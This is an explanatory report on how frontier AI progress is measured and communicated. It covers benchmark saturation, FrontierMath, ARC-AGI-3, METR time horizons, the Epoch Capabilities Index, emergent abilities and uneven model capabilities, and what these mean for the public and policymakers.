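# How the public and policymakers learn how fast frontier AI is improving

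## What does it mean to know how fast AI is improving?

The pace of AI progress is the rate at which the most capable AI systems gain abilities. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build these systems, and their staff can watch a new system improve during training. Everyone else relies on test scores, company announcements, news reports and their own experience with chatbots. Voters, workers, investors and legislators act on this information, though errors can be introduced at several points between a test and the people who hear about it.

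### Basic terms

Arguments about how fast AI is improving mostly concern general-purpose AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines this as models and systems that can perform a variety of tasks, unlike older systems, which served one specialised function. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given date, whether or not its maker has released it. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was a frontier model, but GPT-5 Pro, which held records in 2025, no longer was.

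Capability means what a model can do under good conditions, with suitable instructions, tools and computing time. These conditions greatly affect how well a model performs. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, compared models on a set of programming tasks with and without the best software that outsiders had built around them. In late 2024, the added software raised the average success rate by almost 40%.

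A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, such as fifty mathematics problems worth one point each, that lets researchers compare models. A benchmark becomes saturated when the best models score so high that it no longer separates them. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) set two conditions for saturation: the leading scores are too close together to distinguish statistically, and they approach the highest level that any model has reached. If the scores cluster far below the ceiling, they call this stagnation. They found saturation in 29 of 60 language benchmarks, and it was more common among the older ones.

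The pace of progress is the change in capability per unit of time on a stated measure. For example, AISI tracked the length of cybersecurity tasks that models could complete with a 50% chance of success, measured by how long the tasks take humans. This length is called the time horizon, and AISI estimated that it doubled at least every eight months or so for models up to 2025.

### A benchmark used up in fourteen months

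Epoch AI, an independent research organisation, built the benchmark FrontierMath from unpublished problems because older mathematics tests had become too easy for leading models. In July 2025 it added Tier 4, fifty problems written mostly by professors and postdoctoral researchers. Each author spent weeks on a piece of research, then reduced the result to an answer a computer can check. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, a model may reason at length and run code before submitting an answer, and each answer scores one point or zero.

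The best score at the launch was about 5%, according to *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) by the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI. *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics* (Wolf, 2025) put the leader, OpenAI's o4-mini, at 6.3%, or three of the 48 problems that Epoch AI kept private. Most other leading models scored zero. Epoch AI wrote at the time that AI might not solve some of the problems for decades.

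GPT-5 Pro then solved six problems, or 13%, in a test described in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro solves math problems that stumped every AI model* reported that GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 31% by January 2026, up from 19% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro. GPT-5.4 Pro raised the record to 38%, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 88% in June. In September GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, according to OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*. That is 40 of the 41 private problems then in the set. Astra also solved the one problem that no earlier model had solved.

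The set had shrunk because Epoch AI repaired it. An audit found errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems, and the version that Epoch AI released on June 12, 2026 corrected 12 problems in Tier 4 and dropped seven. Scores rose across the board, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), so some of the rise from 38% to 88% came from corrections to the test rather than better models. GPT-5.4 Pro had solved 18 of the original 48 problems. Suppose it missed all 12 of the corrected problems only because of the errors, and none of the 18 it solved was among the seven dropped. It would then have solved 30 of 41, or 73%. Even on those generous assumptions, the corrections leave about 15 percentage points of the rise unexplained. Epoch AI had also changed the test conditions in November 2025, when it let models use ten times as much text per problem, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1,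 old)*.

OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and has access to part of it, including 28 of the original 48 private Tier 4 problems, but the Tier 4 results do not suggest that its models had seen the answers. GPT-5 Pro solved eight Tier 4 problems over two runs, and Epoch AI counted five of them among the 20 that OpenAI could not see. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro later solved 25% of the Tier 4 problems OpenAI could see and 55% of those it could not. On the easier Tiers 1–3, the same model solved 52% of the problems for which OpenAI had the solutions and 42% of those for which it did not. Epoch AI found neither difference statistically significant.

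Whether Tier 4 is "saturated" depends on which half of the definition is used. Akhtar and colleagues measure how close the scores are with an index from 0 to 1. They divide the gap between the best and fifth-best scores by the standard error of that gap to get R, and the index is exp(−R²). The five scores in OpenAI's launch table range from 97.6% for Astra to 73.2% for Claude Opus 5. With the default settings, they give an index of about 0.18, which is low. Tier 4 could still rank the models behind Astra. But it could hardly register any improvement on Astra, which has only one problem left to solve, and Epoch AI and OpenAI both called it saturated in that sense.

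Once the best model scores near the maximum on a fixed test, the test shows almost no further progress, however quickly the next models improve. A harder test makes progress measurable again. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom collected 68 mathematical conjectures that were still open in August 2026 and asked models to settle them with a budget of $300 each, and Astra settled two.

### Internal, released and everyday AI, and the economy

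People who argue about how fast AI is improving may mean the best model inside a company, the best model customers can buy, the models most people use, or AI's effect on the economy. OpenAI's work in mathematics between August and October 2026 shows how much these can differ.

In August OpenAI announced that an internal version of Astra had produced new results on ten open mathematical problems. The public got the model about a month later. By then OpenAI had a stronger internal model. On September 8 it announced that this model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, and on October 6 that the same unreleased model had solved at least 372 long-standing problems, as reported in Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026). Anyone who judged the frontier by the best product on sale was behind,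 and outsiders could not work out by how much. Some internal models also don't reach the market. OpenAI abandoned the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns.

The gap between internal and released models can also look larger than it is. In *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out that two released models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable, produced at least one of Astra's ten results in their ordinary chat interfaces once people knew to ask. The ability had been publicly available for some time, but nobody had tried it on that question.

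Everyday use changes even more slowly. OpenAI gave Astra first to selected organisations and then to subscribers on its Plus, Pro, Business and Enterprise plans, though Enterprise customers had to switch it on. OpenAI also warned that its published scores came from a research set-up whose output might differ slightly from ChatGPT's. Bengio and colleagues estimated in February 2026 that at least 700 million people used leading AI systems every week, but that fewer than one person in ten used AI across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America.

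In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote that he knew of no direct practical use for any of the October results. He expected uses to follow once mathematicians had absorbed the ideas, and thought that people who kept pointing to the lack of uses misunderstood how mathematics leads to new technology. Absorbing the ideas takes time. The Navier–Stokes proof is 166 dense pages long, and mathematicians interviewed for NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) believed it was correct but had learned very little from it.

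Economic effects can also come before use. Epoch AI estimated that investment in AI data centres, hardware and networks was about 0.8% of US GDP in the first quarter of 2026, and companies spent this money largely because of what they expected AI to do later. In the evidence published before December 2025, Bengio and colleagues found no effect on overall employment, but some signs of weaker demand for early-career workers in occupations exposed to AI, such as writing. Someone who looks only at employment figures will get a very different idea of the pace from someone who looks only at AI's performance in mathematics, though both may have their facts right.

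### From a test to a belief

An outsider can know anything about how fast AI is improving only if somebody measures a capability, somebody discloses the result, a channel such as a newspaper or a government briefing carries it, and a person draws a conclusion. One of Astra's scores can be traced through all four steps.

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle environments that tests how efficiently a model learns new rules. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs it, tested Astra in two ways and reported the results in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Astra scored 62.7% with the standard software, which lets a model carry forward its own notes. It scored 99.9%, at lower cost, with software that also preserved its reasoning from one step to the next. Both scores are valid. The higher one is the better guide to what Astra can do under good conditions, and the lower one is the fairer basis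 for comparing it with rivals tested the standard way. Other measurements can be wrong, as with the faulty FrontierMath problems, or too low, and AISI acknowledged that its own tests may generally underestimate what models can do at their best.

OpenAI disclosed the 99.9% in the opening lines of its launch page and described the set-up in a footnote, which is fairly full disclosure by the field's standards. When it announced the 372 solved problems, it had tried about 4,000 but did not release data on which ones the model failed to solve, so outsiders cannot tell what kinds of mathematics remain hard for it. The reasons for missing results can also be unclear. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) notes that the makers of GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 published no scores on MMLU, an older multiple-choice exam on which top models exceed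 90%. They may have left it out because it is saturated, or for reasons of cost or strategy. Bengio and colleagues observe more generally that developers have incentives to withhold important information.

What people learn also depends on how the results reach them. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* gave both scores and ARC Prize's warning that a perfect result would not prove artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can learn and reason like a human. It also reported a suggestion by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, that people may one day date AGI to about this model. A shorter article, or a headline shared without its article, might include only Brockman's suggestion and the 99.9%. Even a good journalist, who can restore an omitted footnote, cannot report a result that a company has kept to itself.

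Readers can draw a false conclusion from a true report. The most common risk is generalising from one field. Mint's *You were once smarter than AI at math. Yes, even you* describes AI's progress in mathematics from 55% on a grade-school test to a Millennium Prize problem in five years. It also says mathematics may be a special case because answers are right or wrong, so models can learn from their mistakes. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that in September 2026 Astra ranked first in mathematics but trailed Claude Fable 5.1 in software engineering on capability indices (single scores that combine many benchmarks).

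Of these failures, broken problems and half-hearted testing make AI look weaker than it is, while listing successes without the failures makes it look stronger. An outsider therefore has no simple way to correct the news as a whole.

### Who needs to know

Legislators have the clearest stake in knowing how fast AI is improving. Bengio and colleagues note that the best systems improve significantly from month to month, while major laws usually take years to draft and implement. They describe an "evidence dilemma" in which lawmakers who act early may entrench rules that do not work, and those who wait for firm evidence may leave people exposed in the meantime. Some existing rules, for example, apply to models above a certain amount of training computation, but developers have since found ways to raise capability by using more computation when the model is in use. Lawmakers need an estimate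 of the pace of improvement to judge how risky it is to wait.

A worker deciding whether to spend three years learning a skill needs to know whether it will still earn a wage afterwards. An investor in data centres needs to know whether customers will want the capacity when it opens. A voter may have to choose between a candidate who wants to restrain AI development and one who wants to speed it up. None of them needs to follow benchmarks closely, but each decision depends partly on a guess about how capable AI will be some years from now. Even people with staff to advise them often make that guess with little information. Ben Garfinkel, who directs the research organisation GovAI, wrote in GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) that decision-makers often lack essential information about what AI systems can do now, let alone later.

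Each of these estimates is true or false, and better data could settle whether, for example, the length of cyber tasks doubles every eight months. Someone who says "AI is moving too fast" is comparing its speed with one they would prefer, which depends on what they hope for and how much change they think schools, courts or employers can absorb. Two people can accept the same doubling time while one welcomes it and the other is alarmed. Someone can also badly underestimate the pace and still find it too fast. Answers to a poll question about whether AI is moving too fast therefore show approval or disapproval. To find out what people know about the speed, pollsters have to ask a question with a checkable answer.

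## Why is progress in learned systems easier to see and harder to agree on than progress in earlier software?

Programmers of earlier software specified what a program should do, coded those functions and listed the new ones in release notes. A spreadsheet user in 1995 could read a page of text to learn what the latest version added, and check a magazine's speed tests to see whether it recalculated faster than its rivals. People rarely disagreed about what the new features were, though they did argue about whether the features were worth the price.

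Chess programs had a public measure of progress closer to today's AI benchmarks. From the 1980s, hobbyists at the Swedish Chess Computer Association played programs against one another and published a rating list. Such lists use the Elo scale, on which a player rated 200 points above an opponent is expected to score about 76%. Readers could follow the programs' improvement for years before IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Hardly anyone disputed what the ratings meant, because a chess program does one thing and the rules define winning.

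In 2020, Stockfish's developers added a small neural network to the leading chess program that had learned to judge positions from examples. Public rating lists still worked afterward, so training alone doesn't make progress hard to agree on. General-purpose models are harder to rate because they attempt thousands of different tasks, and no single set of rules defines success at all of them.

### Abilities that people find by testing

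A learned system is software whose behaviour comes from training on data and feedback rather than from rules written by programmers. The makers of a language model choose its training text, its size and the kinds of answer to reward. They don't write routines for adding numbers or answering questions in Persian, but a large enough model learns to do both. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) points out that developers do not explicitly include such tasks in training, and that researchers probably don't know everything a model can do. The release notes for a learned system therefore cover only what its makers thought to test.

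Anyone who can type a question can test a language model, because it takes in and returns ordinary text. Karnofsky (2025), in *AI Has Been Surprising for Years*, suggests that readers check claims about AI's vision and speech by uploading a picture or talking to a model. Few people could have tested the AI systems of the 1990s, which were specialised programs that mostly stayed in laboratories.

The same exam can also test models of different ages and makers, whereas no comparable exam could have ranked a spreadsheet, a chess program and a spelling checker. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam from 2020 on which guessing gives 25%, GPT-2 scored 32.4% and GPT-3 scored 43.9%, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. GPT-4 had reached 86.4% by 2023, and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025.

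Training also produces a continuous measure, the loss, of how badly a model predicts text. Researchers have found that loss falls predictably as models grow, over a range that Wei and colleagues put at more than ten-million-fold. Developers can see the loss fall before a model can do anything a user would notice.

### Results depend on the tester

Elicitation, meaning the prompting, tools and effort that a tester uses, can change a result completely, as with Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3. In an early case, Wei and colleagues found that prompting a model to write out its intermediate steps before answering made it better at mathematical word problems, but only if it had roughly 100 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets). Someone who tried the technique on a smaller model would have concluded that it was useless.

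*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, a survey by Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), describes a similar result from Lu and colleagues, who tested four families of models on 22 tasks. Without worked examples in the prompt, the models did little better than guessing on all but two.

Users can choose how much effort current models spend on each answer, and this setting can change which model ranks first. In November 2026, Zvi Mowshowitz observed in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that Claude Fable 5.2 led one widely used index at its maximum effort setting but tied with its rivals one step lower.

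A success shows that a model can do a task at least sometimes, but a failure is much weaker evidence that it can't, since a better prompt or more computing time might have worked. With earlier software, a user could check the manual for a sorting function, and a programmer could read the code. Nobody can yet determine a language model's abilities this way, so one person may treat a failure as a limit of the model while another blames the test.

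Successes can also mislead, because developers train models on text from the web, where benchmark questions and their answers often circulate. If a model has seen the answers, its score partly measures memory. Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety, which made Humanity's Last Exam, a test of about 2,700 expert-level questions, keep an additional set of questions private. Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam (Preview)* (2025) explains that they use this set to check whether models have an advantage on the public questions. Epoch AI ran a similar check on the FrontierMath problems that OpenAI could see. However, outsiders can't inspect private questions for errors and have to trust whoever holds them.

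### Do new abilities appear suddenly?

Wei and colleagues started a long dispute about whether AI improves steadily or in jumps. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that it couldn't have been predicted by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. On a typical chart, performance stays near the level of guessing as models grow, then climbs steeply. Berti and colleagues give the example of three-digit addition, where a model with 6 billion parameters got 1% of sums right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%. If dangerous abilities can appear this way, finding none in today's model is weak evidence that the next one will lack them.

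Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that researchers had mostly created the jumps themselves through their choice of scoring rule. Suppose an answer takes L steps and the model gets each step right with probability p. If the errors are independent, the chance of a wholly correct answer is p multiplied by itself L times, or p^L. For a ten-step answer this gives:

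| Accuracy per step | Average number of steps right | Chance that all ten are right |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 6 | 0.6% |
| 80% | 8 | 11% |
| 90% | 9 | 35% |
| 95% | 9.5 | 60% |
| 99% | 9.9 | 90% |

When a model's accuracy per step on a ten-step task rises from 80% to 95%, it gets only one and a half more steps right on average, but its chance of a perfect answer rises more than fivefold. A short test exaggerates this jump. At 60% accuracy per step, the model answers perfectly about once in 165 tries, so a 100-question test will more often than not give a score of zero.

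Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on GPT-3, which they chose because the public could query it. On multiplication and addition problems, the models' accuracy jumped with size. When the researchers rescored the same answers by how many pieces of each were wrong, the jump became a fairly steady improvement. More test questions showed that even the smallest model did better than chance. In BIG-Bench, a public collection of over 200 tests, they found that more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under just two scoring rules, neither of which gives partial credit.

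Wei and colleagues had already warned that all-or-nothing scoring could disguise gradual gains. Even so, partial credit isn't always the better measure. Berti and colleagues point out that if a model adds 4,237 and 5,487 and gets 2,724, only one digit is wrong, but the answer is off by 7,000. They also list tasks, including translation from French to English, on which performance jumped even with partial credit. And a user who needs all ten steps right experiences the change from 11% to 60% as a jump, even if the accuracy of each step rose gradually.

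Later experiments showed that some jumps are real. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of small models of each size to add numbers, changing only the random starting point. They then tested the models on longer sums than any in training. At many sizes the results fell into two clusters, models that had learned a general method and models that had not. The clusters remained when the researchers replaced all-or-nothing scoring with a continuous measure. The share of models in the successful cluster grew gradually with size. Most researchers train only one model per size, so whether their chart shows a leap or a smooth rise may depend on the random starting points.

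*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared ten training runs at each of five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. The ability to continue a repeated sequence appeared abruptly, at a different point in each run and earlier on average in larger models. Some of the smaller models never acquired it. Its appearance coincided with the model learning which earlier parts of the text to draw on. When the researchers copied the learned attention patterns into a version saved just before the change, that version could do most of what the later one could.

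These were tiny models, because nobody can afford to train a frontier model hundreds of times. Frontier models plausibly learn in the same way, but this is an inference. Evidence from larger collections of models is mixed. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) re-examined 46 tasks and found irregular trends on 28 of them, including sudden breakthroughs and cases where larger models did worse. Berti and colleagues also describe Sun and Wang's analysis of several thousand public models, which found no sharp transition on any of twelve benchmarks.

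Researchers can therefore attribute many, but not all, of the jumps reported in 2022 to scoring. Someone who follows an average over many tasks may see smooth progress, while someone who follows a single ability sees nothing for years and then a leap. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of models, describes the same contrast between average loss and individual abilities. Release schedules add more jumps, because a company may improve a model steadily for months but the public gets all of the improvement on one day.

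### The best and worst of the same model

People's skills tend to go together. Someone who can prove a theorem can almost certainly count the mugs on a table, so an examiner who tests the first needn't test the second. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* explains that this inference fails for current AI, which may excel at one problem and unexpectedly fail at a similar one.

A team at Google tested models on simple questions in *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026). They collected social-media posts about models' elementary mistakes, then wrote new questions of the same kinds. They kept a question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries, and if reviewers agreed that it was simple, that ordinary people could relate to it and that a wrong answer would look absurd. The exam has 544 questions in families of four close variants.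 One question asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When Kelly and colleagues gave a model credit for a family of question variants if it succeeded at least once in repeated attempts, all five scored 100%. When they required consistent success across repeated attempts and all the variants, the five averaged 85.8%, and the best scored 92.4%. Across all 18 models, the gap between the two family scores ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

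If a model is right 97% of the time and its errors are independent, it will get four attempts in a row right only about 89% of the time. That drop matters little to someone who can glance at an answer and ask again, but it matters a lot to a company that wants to process thousands of invoices without anyone checking the results.

People can form opposite impressions of the same model from the exam. One person can truthfully say the best models can solve every family of questions in it, while another can post a screenshot of one of them failing to count mugs. But the exam can't show how often models fail at everyday questions in general, because Kelly and colleagues deliberately picked questions that a model had got wrong in May or June 2026. Google's *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* reports significant progress on the exam over the previous six months and invites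 the public to submit more everyday questions that models get wrong. If enough people look, somebody will probably keep finding new failures as long as models make any.

Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with images than with text. Other tests from November 2026 found similar weaknesses. On *HumanSightBench* (2026), a test of visual perception, the models' counting accuracy ranged from 4.6% to 27.5%, even as their overall scores rose. *TuringSpace* (2026) tested leading models on spatial versions of the puzzles that websites use to tell people from bots. The models could operate the screen adequately, but misreading the picture caused 57.1% of their failures. In one case, a model straightened a crooked photograph, checked the result, concluded that it was level and submitted it, although it was still three degrees off.

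AI models have strengths in vision as well as weaknesses. *FlowBench* (2026) tested how well people and models judge distances and positions in scenes. On questions such as how many objects were near another one, people were right 71.3% of the time and GPT-6 Astra 85.6%. The comparison is only indicative, because people and models answered different subsets of the questions.

Progress is uneven outside vision too. Mowshowitz described GPT-6.2 Astra as very intelligent and very unwise, because it solved extremely hard problems but struggled to work out what the user wanted. People who give it well-defined problems could form a quite different idea of how advanced AI is from people who give it vague tasks.

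### Limits that do not stay put

Models' weaknesses are not permanent, so people have trouble agreeing on a list of them. Karnofsky argues that such a list existed until roughly 2015 and that nobody can write a reliable one now. In 2010, the best computer vision system mislabelled 28.2% of the images in a standard test, compared with 5.1% for the better of two human annotators. By 2015, the best system made fewer errors than that annotator. In 2011, the best speech recognition systems still had error rates above 15%, compared with about 5–6% for people, and they closed the gap in 2016–17.

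Language took a little longer. Winograd schemas are short puzzles that people find trivial, such as deciding what "it" refers to in "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too big." In 2016, a competition offered a prize for getting 90% of them right, but the best entrant barely beat chance. Systems reached 90% by 2019.

Models have also made progress against more recent limits. SimpleBench consists of common-sense questions, such as how many ice cubes remain in a frying pan after three minutes. Kirgis (2026), in *AI is Getting Wiser and Less Dumb*, reports that advanced high-school students score about 75% and that OpenAI's o1, which could do graduate-level mathematics, scored about half that. By March 2026, the best models were roughly at human level. Leading models did poorly on Humanity's Last Exam when it appeared in 2025, but Google's Gemini 3 later scored 48.4%,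 according to Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam*.

Experts have also misjudged why a model failed. GPT-3 did no better than chance on a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. According to Wei and colleagues, its makers suspected the model's basic design or its training objective, and suggested a different kind of model. Google's PaLM, a larger model of the same general type as GPT-3, later beat chance without that change.

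Karnofsky's lesson for policymakers is that for almost anything a person can do, there is a real chance that AI will soon do it too. The history is good evidence against treating any present failure as permanent, but weaker evidence about timing, because a list of limits that AI has overcome leaves out those it hasn't. In 1994 the psychologist Steven Pinker, whom Karnofsky quotes, listed lifting a pencil and walking across a room among the easy human abilities that engineers could not reproduce. Written exams test neither ability. Karnofsky also warns that systems may have matched people on some benchmarks through heavy specialisation or flaws in the tests.

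### Does the definition of intelligence keep moving?

Some AI researchers blame the disagreement on the AI effect, which is people's habit of no longer seeing a task as a sign of intelligence once a machine can do it. Chess is the usual example. It was long regarded as the height of human thought, but after Deep Blue won, many people attributed the victory to brute calculation.

This habit probably explains little of today's disagreement. Several prominent sceptics accept that recent achievements count as progress, and their doubts don't depend on how intelligence is defined. Hanania, in *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology*, agrees that people who predicted very fast improvement were clearly right, but is puzzled by the lack of visible effects on growth, jobs and daily life. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calls AI's real-world abilities impressive,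 but argues from OpenAI's and Google's internal data that they fall far short of what benchmark trends suggest.

Researchers sometimes have good reason to replace a test after a machine passes it, even though this can look like moving the goalposts. When systems reached 90% on Winograd schemas, critics suspected that they were exploiting quirks in the wording of the puzzles. Other researchers built a larger set, WinoGrande, and filtered out questions that simple pattern-matching could solve. People scored 94% on it, while the best systems scored between 59% and 74%, so the suspicion was justified. In 2022 a language model reached 96.1%, and Karnofsky reports that hardly anyone now considers this kind of ambiguity a major challenge for AI. The critics had asked for something specific, and most stopped objecting when they got it.

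The timing of a qualification also helps show whether people changed their standard in response to a result. Scale AI wrote in 2025, while models were still doing badly, that even a high score would not by itself be evidence of general intelligence. So when experts told Live Science that Gemini 3's 48.4% did not mean artificial general intelligence had arrived, they were not introducing a new standard, though they might have seemed to be explaining away a success.

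The habit of raising standards may still have some influence. Karnofsky notes that older benchmarks compared specialised systems with ordinary people, while newer ones tend to compare general-purpose models with experts. That pattern could come from people raising their standards or from researchers needing tests that current models can't yet pass. A sceptic can remove the doubt by saying in advance which result would change their mind.

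## How do the public measures of progress work, and where do they mislead?

A benchmark that stays useful for only fourteen months can't show how fast AI has improved over six years. To measure progress over longer periods, researchers have built several scales that don't stop at 100%. One uses the length of the tasks that models can finish. Others combine many benchmarks into a single score, count users' votes, or track how well a model predicts text. All have weaknesses, and data from inside AI companies suggests that the most famous one greatly overstates how reliably models do ordinary work.

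### The length of task a model can finish

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit of about 30 people in Berkeley, California, publishes the most closely watched chart in AI. It plots each model's time horizon against its release date. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* reports that researchers and Wall Street investors search the chart for signs that the boom is speeding up or tailing off, and that AI companies compete for the highest point on it.

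METR starts by having skilled people do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and timing those who succeed. According to Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*, the first version of the set ranged from 66 single-step tasks that take a person between 1 and 30 seconds to research problems on which most experts can make some progress in eight hours. One of the longest tasks is to write code that matches payments from different time zones in different currencies. It took experts 23 hours and 37 minutes on average, according to Marcus's *The latest AI scaling graph*.

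METR then gives the same tasks to AI models and records which ones they complete. Measuring tasks by how long they take people puts very easy and very hard ones on the same scale, so a single chart can include GPT-2, which managed two-second tasks in 2019, and models that can write whole programs.

To get one number per model, METR fits a logistic curve to the successes and failures. The chance of success on a task that takes a person time t is

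σ(β(log₂ h − log₂ t)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

Here h is the 50% time horizon. When t equals h, the part in brackets is zero, and σ(0) is one half. The number β sets how quickly success falls off each time the task gets twice as long. If h is 16 hours and β is 0.6, the curve gives:

| Time the task takes a person | Chance that the model succeeds |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 97% |
| 1 hour | 92% |
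| 3.2 hours | 80% |
| 16 hours | 50% |
| 64 hours | 23% |

The 80% horizon comes from solving σ(x) = 0.8, which gives x = ln 4, or about 1.39. Dividing by 0.6 gives 2.3 doublings, so the 80% horizon is about a fifth of the 50% horizon. For 99% reliability, the same calculation gives 7.7 doublings, so a 50% horizon of 16 hours corresponds to a 99% horizon of less than five minutes. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that measuring one would require many more tasks, all very short, and that a few broken tasks could distort the result. METR expects the trend at higher reliability to resemble the trends at 50% and 80%, which are very similar to each other.

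A model with a 16-hour horizon may finish a 16-hour task in minutes, though people often take the figure to mean that the model works for 16 hours. The curve also averages over tasks of a given length, so it would look the same whether a model solved every 16-hour task on half its attempts or solved half of the tasks every time and the rest never. A customer would find those two models very different to work with.

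### Recent horizons and the shortage of long tasks

*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists the horizon as about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, 4 minutes for GPT-4, 40 minutes for o1 in December 2024 and 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025. Claude Opus 4.5 followed at 4 hours and 50 minutes, which METR's David Rein discusses in AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), and Claude Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours in February 2026. METR reported at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview.

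METR originally estimated that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, which means it grew 3.3-fold each year. In January 2026 it added longer tasks, removed flawed ones and recalculated. On the new set, the horizon had doubled about every 131 days (4.3 months) since 2023, or grown about sevenfold each year.

The newest estimates are the least certain. METR can estimate a model's horizon precisely only if the model fails a fair number of tasks. If it solves almost all of them, a horizon of 20 hours fits the results nearly as well as one of 50. METR (2026) said in its January update that even the enlarged set contained relatively few tasks that the latest models couldn't do, and that it was working on harder ones. When it tested Mythos Preview, only 5 of its 228 tasks took people 16 hours or longer, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, and METR called the result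 "the upper end of what we can measure without new tasks".

The 95% confidence interval for Mythos Preview was 8.5 to 55 hours. For Opus 4.6 it was 5 to 66 hours, a range of 3.7 doublings, or sixteen months of progress at the recent rate. As Lee points out, an interval that wide makes it impossible to tell real acceleration from chance. Yet many people took Opus 4.6's score as proof that AI was speeding up, because it was about twice that of GPT-5.2, released only two months earlier. Rein said that METR really means it when it calls the measurement extremely noisy.

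### Tidy tasks

Longer tasks would narrow the intervals but wouldn't show whether METR's tasks resemble real work. Each task comes with complete instructions and a scoring program, and the model doesn't have to deal with colleagues or clients. METR's researchers rated their longer tasks for messiness on a scale up to 16. The average was 3.2 and no task scored above 8, whereas they would give "write a good research paper" between 9 and 15. The trend was about the same for the messier and tidier tasks, which is mildly reassuring, but none was as messy as a typical week of office work.

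METR has found that its results depend heavily on how it scores the work. When its researchers judged solutions as a whole instead of running automatic tests, the models scored substantially lower. In March 2026 it examined code changes that AI agents had written for SWE-bench Verified, a popular programming benchmark. METR's *Notes* reports that the software's maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the tests.

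Marcus objects to the scale itself, because the time a task takes a person is a doubtful guide to how hard it is for a machine. There is good evidence for this. When METR first published the chart, leading models could complete some programming tasks that take people hours but couldn't solve visual puzzles that take a few minutes. Human time is a reasonably good measure of difficulty for software tasks, where models tend to fail more often as tasks get longer. But a model with a 16-hour horizon in programming may not be able to do 16 hours of a lawyer's or a plumber's work.

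### Many benchmarks on one scale

Epoch AI links benchmarks together to deal with the problem of tests becoming too easy. Its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gives each model a capability score C and each benchmark a difficulty D on the same scale. It assumes that a model's result on a benchmark is σ(α(C − D)), where σ is the logistic function and α describes how sharply that benchmark separates weak models from strong ones. Epoch AI then finds the values of C, D and α that best fit all the published results. Examiners use much the same method to compare pupils who sat different exams.

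Suppose model A scores 88% on an old test and 12% on a new one, and α is 1 for both. Since σ(2) is 0.88 and σ(−2) is 0.12, A is two units above the old test and two below the new one, so the new test is four units harder. Model B has taken only the new test and scored 50%, which puts it level with that test and two units above A. The index implies that B would score 98% on the old test. In this way, a chain of overlapping tests can connect models that have no benchmark in common.

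The units are arbitrary, like those of an IQ scale, so ten points at the top needn't represent the same gain in ability as ten points at the bottom. Saying that AI is improving "by 14 points a year" means little until somebody ties the points to something else. Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs* gives a common rule of thumb that, among the models METR has tested, about five points went with each doubling of the 80% time horizon. At 14 points a year, the time horizon would double 2.8 times annually, or once every 4.3 months. This matches METR's own estimate, but the rule comes from METR's data, so the match isn't independent confirmation.

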